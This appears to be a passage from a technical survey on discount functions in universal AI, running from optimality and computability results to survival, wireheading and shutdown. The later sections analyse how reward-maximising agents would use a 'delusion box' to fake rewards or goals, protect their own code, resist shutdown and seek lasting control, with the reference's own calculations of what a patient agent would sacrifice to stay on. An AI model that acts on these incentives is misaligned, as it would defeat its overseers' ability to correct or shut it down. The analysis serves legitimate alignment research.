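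No program can implement this agent exactly. Any deterministic, computable policy fails the weak standard, because an environment could run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 only for actions the program would not choose. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could meet the standard.

### Tests as long as a lifetime

With quadratic weights, no policy meets even the weak standard, whether or not it is computable. The effective horizon now equals the agent's age, so the proof uses tests that last as long as the agent has already lived:

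1. In the first environment, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4.
2. Suppose the agent plays down from step t to step 2t. These steps hold half of its remaining weight at step t, so the test lowers its value there by about 1/8. It also lowers the agent's value at many earlier and later steps, and the average gap over the first 2t steps is about 1/16. If the agent ran such tests infinitely often, the average gap could not tend to zero. It therefore runs none after some step T.
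3. In the second environment, a run of downs from any step t after T until step 2t unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never finds this out.
4. At any late step, always playing down is worth about 5/8 in the second environment. The agent gets at most 1/2, so the gap stays at about 1/8 or more.

At step 1,000, the agent would have to test until step 2,000. By then its horizon would have doubled, so if the test found nothing, ruling out the next hidden reward would take another 2,000 steps. A geometric agent's horizon stays the same, so it can keep repeating each test that matters to it while the share of time it spends testing shrinks.

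Lattimore and Hutter expect the negative result to hold for other computable weights whose effective horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and the positive result to hold if the horizon grows no faster than the logarithm of age. They prove neither extension in their paper, and many horizon functions lie between these two growth rates. For example, weights of e^(−√k)/√k give an effective horizon of about 139 steps at step 10,000, which is far longer than the logarithm of age but far shorter than age.

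Bounding the total reward instead of discounting does not help either. Lattimore and Hutter note that the negative results still hold but the positive one no longer does.

### Where a growing horizon helps

In 2002, Hutter reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about ergodic Markov decision processes. In an ergodic process, at least one policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can always return to a state and try a different action.

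Hutter's standard, called self-optimising, is stricter than strong asymptotic optimality. The gap must tend to zero after any past sequence of actions, even one the agent did not choose and learned nothing from. He proves that self-optimising policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes if the weights are summable and the ratio of each weight to the one before it tends to 1. Quadratic weights meet both conditions, but geometric weights fail the second because their ratio is always γ.

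His proof uses a policy that ignores everything before step k, acts at random for the next d steps to estimate how the environment behaves, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√d. If the discount weights fall slowly enough, d can grow with k while the random steps take up a share of the remaining weight that shrinks to zero.

The same trade-off appears without discounting, when the agent has a known lifetime of m steps. Longer exploration wastes more of the lifetime but gives better estimates. Hutter balances the two by having the agent explore for about m^(2/3) steps, or about 10,000 steps in a lifetime of a million. The loss per step then shrinks like m^(−1/3).

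An agent that maximises expected value under a prior does not need this schedule built in. Hutter shows that if some policy is self-optimising for a countable class of environments, the best policy under a prior over that class is too.

The simplest case is a bandit, a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5. The agent gives a probability of 1% to machine B always paying 1, and 99% to it always paying nothing. A single try would settle the matter. With γ = 0.9, that try uses 10% of the remaining weight, and the agent never makes it unless its probability for the good machine is above 1/11. The quadratic agent tries machine B at step 196, when the try uses only about 0.5% of its remaining weight. (Step 197 would be equally good.)

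Hutter's result and the later impossibility theorem are compatible because they cover different environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the exploration needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the agent's age. In the class of all computable environments, finding a hidden reward can require a longer test the older the agent is. The table shows the share of remaining weight that each kind of test uses up.

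| Agent's age | 100-step test, γ = 0.9 | 100-step test, quadratic | Test as long as the agent's age, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.01% | 50% |

The second column is consistent with the success of geometric weights under the weak standard. A 100-step test affects a geometric agent's value only during the test and for a few dozen steps before it, so if such tests are rare, the average gap hardly changes.

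Which horizon is better for learning therefore depends on what the designer can assume about the world. If mistakes are reversible and the world's rules stay the same, a longer horizon makes exploration worthwhile. If rewards may lie behind tests of any length, a shorter horizon makes success easier, partly because it lowers the standard for success. The geometric agent can ignore rewards that take too long to reach, but it discovers no more than the quadratic one.

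### Random exploration and regret

A different standard, convergence in mean, is easier for patient agents to meet. It requires the expected gap at step t to tend to zero as t grows. Leike studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. He proves that this method meets the standard, even in environments with randomness.

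This standard permits tests that sacrifice reward if their probability falls over time. In the two quadratic environments above, for instance, an agent could start a test at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each lasting until the next step on the list. If it runs the ith test with probability 1/i, the expected gap tends to zero. Because these probabilities add up to infinity, the agent is certain to find the hidden reward eventually if there is one. If there is none, it keeps running tests forever, and each one raises the average gap again. It therefore meets Leike's standard but fails the weak one.

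Leike also connects asymptotic optimality to regret, the total reward the agent misses compared with following the best policy from the start. Regret is sublinear if the loss per step tends to zero. An agent in a trap can count as asymptotically optimal while its regret grows at every step, so Leike must assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Under this recoverability assumption, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret.

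The horizon also matters here because regret counts undiscounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the sum of an agent's values at steps 1 to n differs from the sum of its rewards over those steps by at most 9, however large n is. A small average gap is therefore good evidence about what the agent has earned. Under quadratic weights, the sum of the values equals half of the rewards up to step n plus a contribution from later rewards, which can be as large as n/2. A quadratic agent can thus have high average values because of rewards it has yet to receive, which makes it harder to derive low regret from a small gap when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

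Kim and Lee relax the strong standard in another way, requiring only that the gap eventually stays below a chosen tolerance. They prove that their agent AIQI meets this weaker standard with geometric weights. AIQI takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step, so it never stops exploring. In the first pair of environments above, an agent with an exploration rate of 0.001 would choose down three times in a row by chance about once every 8 billion steps. The proof assumes that the hypotheses AIQI considers include the true distribution of its own future rewards.

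More patience makes the requirements of this proof stricter. The table gives the settings that the theorem needs for a tolerance of 0.1.

| Setting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exploration rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Steps of reward that AIQI predicts | 66 | 917 |
| Fewest levels for rounding predicted returns | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With two actions, the proof also requires predictive probabilities accurate to within about 10^(−129) at γ = 0.9 and 10^(−1682) at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures from a proof about the infinite long run, so they do not show how quickly AIQI would learn in practice.

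Kim and Lee extend the result to any weights whose successive ratios eventually stay below some number less than 1. They describe such weights as falling faster than a geometric sequence. This condition keeps the effective horizon bounded. Hutter's result requires the ratio to tend to 1, so no horizon function satisfies both conditions.

### Computing the best action

Even with unlimited data, an agent has to work out its best action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, ask how far beyond ordinary computation this problem is. Their main test is whether AIXI is limit computable, meaning that some program could produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become correct. They argue that an ideal agent that fails this test would be useless as a guide to practical research.

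The table gives the level of computation sufficient in each case. Level 1 is ordinary computation and level 2 is limit computation. From level 3 up, the guessing program can also consult an oracle. The level 3 oracle answers whether any given program halts, and the oracle at each higher level answers harder questions.

| Agent | Horizon | Best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, usual definition of value | Infinite, discounted | 4 | 3 |
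| AIXI, usual definition of value | Fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, recursive definition of value | Infinite or fixed | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Infinite or fixed | 2 | 1 |

A nearly optimal policy has a value within a chosen tolerance of the maximum. It is easier to compute than an optimal one because the agent doesn't have to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. When the agent has a fixed lifetime, a single program must find a policy for any lifetime the user enters. If it had to handle only one lifetime, the answer would be a finite table, which some program could print.

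An infinite horizon is manageable if the agent knows its environment and the environment never ends, because the agent can then ignore everything beyond a suitable effective horizon and lose almost nothing. But AIXI also considers programs that may stop producing observations, and no general method can identify them in advance.

The usual definition of value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, is poorly suited to environments that can end. It adds up the rewards until a cut-off date, counting only histories that last until that date, and then moves the cut-off towards infinity. In the limit, it ignores all rewards from histories that end. Moving the cut-off later can raise the value by including more rewards or lower it by excluding more histories, so a calculation up to any finite date gives no reliable lower bound. For some choices of the programming language behind AIXI's prior, even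 a nearly optimal policy is not limit computable under this definition.

The recursive definition weights each reward by the probability of receiving it, and still counts the reward if the environment ends afterwards. Ring and Orseau's value recursion treats endings the same way. Since rewards are never negative, moving the cut-off later never lowers the value. A program can therefore approach the value through better and better estimates, so a nearly best policy with an infinite horizon becomes limit computable, as with a fixed lifetime.

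The two definitions can also recommend different actions. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no more rewards. The iterative agent chooses the tiny reward because it ignores rewards in any history that ends, while the recursive agent chooses the reward of 1. Leike and Hutter take no position on whether an agent should expect its environment to end, and they prefer the recursive definition mainly because it is easier to compute.

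## Discounting as a chance of ending, and agents that protect themselves

Discount weights can describe a risk instead of a preference. If an agent cares about all steps equally but might stop existing, it should weight each future reward by its chance of surviving to receive it. On this reading, a horizon function represents the agent's belief about its survival, and an agent that can influence its survival may have a reason to protect itself.

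### A known risk of ending

Suppose that after each step there is a 1 − γ chance that the process ends, with no further rewards. An agent at step t then reaches step t+1 with probability γ, step t+2 with probability γ², and step k with probability γ^(k−t). Its expected total reward therefore weights the reward at step k by γ^(k−t), which is geometric discounting.

With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 10 rewards on average, counting the present one, and its chance of survival falls to one half after about 6.6 steps. So Hutter's measure 1/(1−γ) is the agent's mean remaining lifetime, and the effective horizon is its median remaining lifetime.

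Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, express the risk of ending per unit of time as a hazard rate λ, with γ = e^(−λ). A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105. They argue that a discount function gives every policy the same value as the matching risk would, so training with discounting can prepare a policy for dangers absent from its training. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the similar example of a creditor, who should charge interest in line with the borrower's risk of default.

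An agent can also discount both because it might not survive and because it prefers earlier rewards. In *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005), an outside observer sees only the joint effect of the two on the agent's choices. For example, an agent that prefers earlier rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and survives each step with probability 0.9 acts like one that discounts by 0.891 per step and is certain to survive.

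Whether discounting represents a real chance of ending matters once the agent can change that chance. If the agent receives 1 per step and faces a 10% risk of ending at each step, its value is 10, and halving the risk would double that to 20. An agent that discounts by 0.9 in a world that never ends also has a value of 10, but it has no risk to reduce.

### A risk of unknown size

In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that hyperbolic discounting can arise when the hazard is constant but the agent does not know how large it is. The agent then has to average its chance of survival over all possible hazards. Suppose its prior over λ is exponential with mean c, so that the density is (1/c)e^(−λ/c). For a given λ, the chance of surviving a delay d is e^(−λd). The average is

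∫ from 0 to ∞ of (1/c) · e^(−λ/c) · e^(−λd) dλ = (1/c) / (1/c + d) = 1/(1 + cd)

These are the hyperbolic weights, with c equal to the average hazard.

The curve flattens because long survival is much more likely when the hazard is low. For example, if the chance of ending is equally likely to be 50% at every step or 10% at every step, the first step of delay cuts the weight by 30%. The eleventh cuts it by only about 10%, because nearly all the remaining probability of survival comes from the 10% case.

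Other priors give different curves. Halevy uses a gamma prior, which leads to weights of the form 1/(1 + cd)^β when the hazard is constant. Lattimore and Hutter suggest these weights, with β slightly above 1, as a summable version of hyperbolic discounting.

Under the hazard reading, the sum of the survival probabilities is the expected number of steps the agent will live, so summability means that this expected lifetime is finite. This interpretation is an inference from the formulas and has no source of its own. With c = 1 and β = 1, the agent has an even chance of surviving one step and is certain to end eventually, yet its expected lifetime is infinite because the exponential prior gives too much probability to hazards near zero, where lifetimes are very long. With β above 1, the prior density falls to zero as the hazard does, and the expected lifetime is finite.

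### Updating on survival

An agent that is still running has evidence that its hazard is low. Count time from 0, when the agent starts. Surviving until t multiplies the prior density by e^(−λt), so the new density is again exponential, now with mean c/(1 + ct). With c = 1, the estimated hazard falls from 1 at the start to 1/11 at time 10. The chance of surviving from t to a later date k is then

w(t,k) = (1 + ct)/(1 + ck)

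This is a special case of a formula in Halevy's paper. At any given t, the numerator is the same for every future date, so these weights pass the proportionality test for time-consistency. Their total is still infinite, because the sum of 1/(1 + ck) is infinite and multiplying it by a positive number cannot make it finite.

In the earlier example of a reversed plan, a hyperbolic agent with c = 1 planned to wait for 0.9 at step 3 but then took 0.5 at step 2. If step 1 is time 0, the updating agent also plans to wait. At step 2, its weight on step 3 is 2/3 instead of 1/2, so waiting is worth 0.6, more than the 0.5 it could take immediately, and it keeps its plan.

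Halevy proves a more general result for Bayesian agents whose pure time preference depends only on delay. Such an agent keeps its plans if and only if that preference is geometric, whatever the pattern of mortality risk. The updating agent above fits this result because it has no pure time preference.

We can also read the general test for time-consistency as Bayes' rule. If w(1,k) is the probability of surviving from step 1 to step k, an agent that has reached step t should divide it by w(1,t). This factor is the same for every k, as the test requires. Under this reading, an agent with a moving window always expects to last exactly m more steps and then end, however often this belief turns out to be wrong. Quadratic weights describe a risk that falls with age. The chance of ending after step t is 2/(t+2), which is two thirds at step 1 and about 2% at step 100.

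Human mortality rises with age after childhood, which seems to conflict with a falling hazard. Halevy answers that people may not know how frail they are, so survival can lower their estimate of the risk even while the true risk grows. If the prior over frailty is exponential, the estimated hazard falls only if its initial value exceeds the rate at which the risk grows. With growth of 9% a year, a person would have to initially expect a hazard above 9% a year, which is very pessimistic for a young adult. The argument is more convincing for promises, because someone who suspects that some promises are empty should become more trusting once a promise has been kept.

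Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. In their example, a person decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but postpones the work when 1 April is near. They say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because the person should lower their estimate of the hazard as time passes and the task doesn't disappear, and so become more determined to keep to the plan.

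Their objection is right about reversals but overstates the contrary effect. Under (1 + ct)/(1 + ck), the ratio between the weights on the two April dates is the same in February as in March, so the person's preference stays the same. The person's estimate of the hazard does fall, but the February plan already took this into account, because the plan mattered only if the task still existed in April.

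Dasgupta and Maskin note that authors use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean both greater patience about more distant choices and a change of mind about the same choice as time passes. Sozou's model produces only the greater patience.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain changes of mind by making the timing of the reward uncertain. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a better blackberry bush that will probably ripen later, and either might ripen early. As time passes without ripe fruit, the chance of early ripening shrinks. This lowers the value of watching the blackberry bush more, because blackberries are the larger prize. The bird may therefore switch to the raspberries, which is rational and which it could have foreseen.

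### The missing probability in AIXI's prior

AIXI's beliefs include a risk of ending, because some of the programs it considers stop producing observations. Suppose that after some history and action, programs with 70% of the weight predict one observation, programs with 20% predict another, and programs with 10% produce nothing. The probabilities of the two observations then add up to only 0.9.

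Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Dying means receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. This definition suits the framework because a policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with an observation.

They prove that each policy's value stays the same if death instead leads to a state with a reward of 0 at every later step. AIXI therefore acts as if death were worth 0, although death is not part of its definition.

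### Shifting the rewards

Adding a constant to every reward does not change an agent's choices in a world that cannot end, because every policy gains the same amount. If the world can end, however, a policy gains the constant only at steps the agent survives to reach, while the value of death stays at 0.

Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and an action that leads to certain immediate death is available, the agent will take it. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns 0.5 per step has a value of 5 if it lives forever, which is better than the value of 0 it gets from dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the value of living forever to −5, so the agent prefers to die.

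The shift can change choices even if every reward stays positive, as an example from Wyeth and Hutter makes clear. A safe action pays 1 at each step. A risky action pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the world before each payment. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 0.75 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42. The agent would still avoid certain death, but it now accepts a 50% risk of death at every step. (Wyeth and Hutter give only the original values. The shifted ones follow from the same formula.)

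Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent that wanted to end itself would do so once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Designers would not have to specify which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. But Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

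### Growing belief in survival

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe one that produces the same observations in the same proportions but never ends. Each time the agent survives a risk, it considers the safe world more likely. Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely and the risky one has a 10% chance of death per step. If the agent survives 44 steps, the odds against the risky world are about 100 to 1.

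The agent can never observe its own death, which would be the strongest evidence that it is in the risky world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to zero as it keeps acting, even if the true risk does not. This limit matters little in practice if the risk is a constant 10% per step, because the agent has only about a 1% chance of surviving 44 steps. But any agent that does survive that long will badly underestimate the risk. Sozou's updating agent has the same problem, because its estimate c/(1 + ct) falls towards zero as long as it survives, whatever the true risk.

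This confidence covers only the actions the agent takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is safe. It can become sure that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it.

A falling estimate of risk also lengthens the agent's horizon, although Martin and colleagues do not make this deduction. The weight on the next step is γ multiplied by the estimated chance of survival. With γ = 0.99, an agent that expects a 10% risk at every step has an effective horizon of 6 steps. If its estimate later falls to zero, the horizon grows to 69 steps, even though its discount function has not changed.

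### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may only be leaving the future unspecified. They therefore treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability among the possible futures and uses the distribution that gives the lowest expected utility.

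The tool for this is the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that do not add up to 1. Suppose a utility of 1 has probability 0.7, a utility of 0.5 has probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 could go to any future with a utility of at least 0.2. The integral uses the lowest of these utilities, 0.2, for the remaining probability, so the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82.

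If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 at every step, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the usual recursive value, so an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 makes the same choices under either interpretation.

With other rewards, the interpretations can give different results. In the example with payments of 1 and 2, the worst possible future still pays 1 at every step. The safe policy is worth 1 as before, but the risky one is now worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Subtracting a constant from all rewards would also lower the worst case, so the ranking of policies would stay the same. An agent with negative rewards would no longer seek out the missing probability, because it would expect the worst possible rewards there instead of 0. Wyeth and Hutter do not work out these consequences, but they follow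 from the definition.

Their approach also makes value easier to approximate in some cases, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. One alternative is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, in which case the agent would never expect to end.

### The delusion box

In these models, survival matters because it gives access to more rewards. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can produce those rewards itself. They place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's inputs. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program that can rewrite the next observation, including the reward.

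Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. For the reward-seeking agent, the argument compares two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it doesn't use the box. Values are averages per step.

- Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not.
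- Leaving the box alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), because the reward is at most 1 if there is no box.

The agent must therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 if ordinary rewards average 0.5, and about 0.91 if they average 0.9.

The agent may well start earlier, since the bounds assume that a failed attempt yields no reward and that a world without the box gives the maximum reward. If ordinary rewards average 0.5 in both cases and a failed attempt doesn't reduce them, any positive probability is enough.

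The threshold does not depend on the window, because a longer window multiplies both values by the same number. This assumes that the box works immediately. If overwriting the inputs took n steps without reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 that was sure of success would do it only if 0.9^n exceeded 0.5, which means six steps or fewer. A short horizon can protect against slow forms of tampering, but not against the instant kind in Ring and Orseau's model.

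For the goal-seeking agent, patience has a different effect. Ring and Orseau argue that it will fake its goal once P exceeds 2^(−s), where s is the number of steps that faking saves. If faking takes two steps and the real route takes seven, a probability of about 3% is enough. Replacing their weights with γ = 0.99 raises this threshold to about 95%, because a patient agent gains little from arriving five steps sooner. (This extension is a deduction from their formula.)

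The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, to give itself inputs that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently, because it learns little about the world from observations it has written itself.

### When the agent's code can change

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They define a survival agent whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves in the same way, at least in a special case:

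1. The agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
2. The original code can always set the reward to 1, so an optimal agent receives 1 whenever its code is intact.
3. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. Both agents have the same horizon function, so they make the same choices.

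The agent in this argument already knows its environment and can still see outside the box. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn, but they do not prove it. The result also depends on the simpleton receiving the lowest possible reward. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the simpleton's reward of 0 would be the highest possible, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

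An agent that wants to survive may still stop learning about its dangers. Ring and Orseau describe a world where one action deletes the agent's code for a step and then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this world likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it will not notice if the action later becomes harmless.

### Varying the window

Shortening the window separates the motive to survive from the motive to overwrite inputs. This follows from Ring and Orseau's formulas, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The current code programs the box for the current step. If the environment replaces that code during the step, the loss of reward begins only at the next step.

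The table shows the value of an agent that sets every reward to 1, first if its code stays intact and then if the simpleton permanently replaces it after the current step. The threshold for overwriting inputs assumes ordinary rewards of 0.5.

| Weights | Code intact | Code replaced | Share of value lost | Threshold for overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present step only (m = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 2/3 |
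| Present and next step (m = 1) | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2/3 |
| Ten steps (m = 9) | 10 | 1 | 90% | 2/3 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 2/3 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99% | 2/3 |

An agent that puts weight only on the present step loses nothing when its code changes, so in this model it has no motive to survive or protect its code. It still gains from setting the current reward to 1, so making an agent completely myopic would leave it just as willing to tamper with its inputs. With geometric weights, the share of value that depends on survival equals γ, but this doesn't settle how much the agent would give up to protect that share.

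Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility by its code after the current step, but their argument uses the code before it. This mismatch hardly matters over a long window. With m = 0, however, the survival agent as they define it still protects its code for one step, while the reward-seeking agent does not.

Whether a completely myopic agent has any motive to survive depends on when death comes. In the model of Martin and colleagues, death comes before the current reward. If that reward would be positive, the agent avoids an action that kills it immediately, but it ignores the risk of dying at the next step. An agent with a fixed lifetime also has only the current reward left to count at its last step L. In Ring and Orseau's model, it is then indifferent to whether its code survives, but it can still gain by overwriting one more reward.

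## How patience raises the stakes of power and shutdown

An agent that earns positive utility while it runs loses all its later utility at shutdown. The more weight it gives to later steps, the more it should be willing to give up now to keep running. A short calculation gives the amount for each type of horizon function. (The calculation is this reference's own and does not come from a published source.)

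### The price of staying on

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step while it runs and 0 after shutdown. It may face shutdown immediately after the present step. By giving up c at the present step, it can cut the probability of that shutdown by p. The payment costs it c times the present weight and gains it p times the total weight on all later steps. The agent therefore pays whenever

c < p · (total later weight) / (present weight)

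For geometric weights, the ratio is γ + γ² + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). For quadratic weights at step t, it is 1/(t+1) divided by 1/(t(t+1)), which equals t.

| Horizon function | Limit on c | Limit when p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 9p | 0.09 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 99p | 0.99 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 999p | 9.99 |
| Moving window with m later steps | mp | 0.09 for m = 9 |
| Fixed lifetime ending at step L | (L−t)p | For L = 1,000: 9.9 at step 10, 0 at step 1,000 |
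| Quadratic | tp | 0.1 at step 10, 10 at step 1,000 |
| Hyperbolic, or any other non-summable weights | No finite limit | No finite limit |

A limit above 1 exceeds the present reward, so the agent can give up that much only if its utility at a step can be negative or if it can spread the loss over several steps. If the trade requires giving up nothing, every agent that gives later steps any weight, however small, will make it.

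The quadratic agent would give up 100 times as much to avoid shutdown at step 1,000 as at step 10. Designers who tested it when it was young would underestimate how hard it would later work to avoid shutdown. An agent with a fixed lifetime would give up less as it aged.

The last row assumes that nothing else can end the agent. If the agent also faces an unavoidable 1% risk of ending at each step, the limit for a hyperbolic agent with c = 1 in its weights is only about 3.65p, and the limit for γ = 0.999 falls from 999p to 90p. But if the hyperbolic agent gives any positive probability to a future without such risks, its limit is infinite again.

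Patience matters even more if the agent can remove a recurring risk for good. With a 1% risk of shutdown after every step, permanent safety is worth 0.83 to an agent with γ = 0.9, about 50 with γ = 0.99 and about 909 with γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit for a single danger by 11, but the value of permanent safety by 60. A patient agent therefore has an especially strong reason to seek lasting control over whether it keeps running.

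### Options across many reward functions

The calculation assumes that running is worth more than shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how often this is true when the reward function could be almost anything. Their agent knows its environment, which is a finite Markov decision process. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and it has its own reward, so it is the best state under some reward functions.

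They compare reward functions by shuffling the same rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. They also define the power of a state s, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ · average of [best value from s − reward at s]

The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting the reward at s removes what the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of the two rewards.

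Neither of these numbers depends on γ, but the more patient an agent is, the less a reversible move can change its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. This bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A single move can therefore change a very patient agent's POWER by a large amount only if the agent cannot undo it in one step, as with shutdown.

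Turner and colleagues prove one set of results for every γ from 0 to 1. An action tends to be optimal, and to lead to at least as much POWER as another action, if the futures it allows contain a copy of the futures the other allows. The copy must match step by step, with only the names of the states changed, and the results require further conditions on which states the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such strict symmetries.

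The result about shutdown needs less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up. Since it can usually settle in many states other than shutdown, avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, the game-over screen is only one of thousands of states where the agent could settle, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's normal score.

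### The role of the undiscounted limit

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows what changes when the agent discounts. An agent at a fork can shut down immediately or enter a corridor. The corridor takes two steps and leads to three rooms, and the agent must pick one and stay there forever. If the reward in each state is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is the better choice with probability

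1/2 − γ²/4

The probability that shutdown is optimal is 50% for an agent that looks only at the next state, about 30% at γ = 0.9 and 25.5% at γ = 0.99. It never falls below 25%, because shutdown has a one in four chance of being the best of the four resting places. With 99 rooms instead of three, the minimum would be 1%. In this environment, patience makes avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal, but the number of resting places limits how likely it can become.

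Now suppose that every state gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. The 0 can be in any of seven states, which makes seven rearrangements. If it is at either step of the corridor, shutdown is better. If it is in the shutdown state, the corridor is better. In the other four cases, the two choices tie. So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is better in two rearrangements and worse in one. With average reward, a brief loss in the corridor has no effect, so shutdown is worse in one rearrangement and better in none.

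The theorem about average reward therefore does not extend automatically to discounting agents, even those with γ very close to 1. The exception depends on ties in reward between states where the agent can stay. If the shutdown state and the three rooms all give different rewards, an agent with a high enough γ makes the same choice as one that maximises average reward.

Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average reward and γ near 1 to future work. They do prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the undiscounted limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But an action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is an average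 over reward functions, so very high values under a few of them can raise it.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This is the claim most relevant to a struggle over power. They caution that real environments are often only partly observable and that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies.

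### Thornley's third theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of a set of reward functions. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's First Theorem gives conditions under which an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the press. His Third Theorem is about what the agent will sacrifice.

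The Third Theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive, and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of shutdown. The agents discussed so far meet these conditions whenever their options have finite values, because each option's value is then a single number.

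Patience here means that the agent accepts a loss of e at an earlier step for a large enough gain at a later one, and refuses the reverse trade if the later loss is large enough. The proof goes as follows:

1. Compare a life in which the agent keeps running with one that is identical until someone presses the button. The agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Suppose it doesn't prefer the shorter life. Because it is patient, it would improve the longer life by giving up e early on for a larger gain after the date of the shutdown.
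3. By transitivity, it prefers this improved life to the shorter one. It therefore accepts an early loss of e in exchange for avoiding shutdown and receiving the later gain.
4. If it prefers the shorter life instead, the reverse argument shows that it would give up utility to cause shutdown.

In Thornley's example, an agent gets a utility of 1 for each fact it discovers. He argues that, to be even slightly useful, it should prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1. If it is also indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step without finding anything, it will give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2 and find 101 facts instead.

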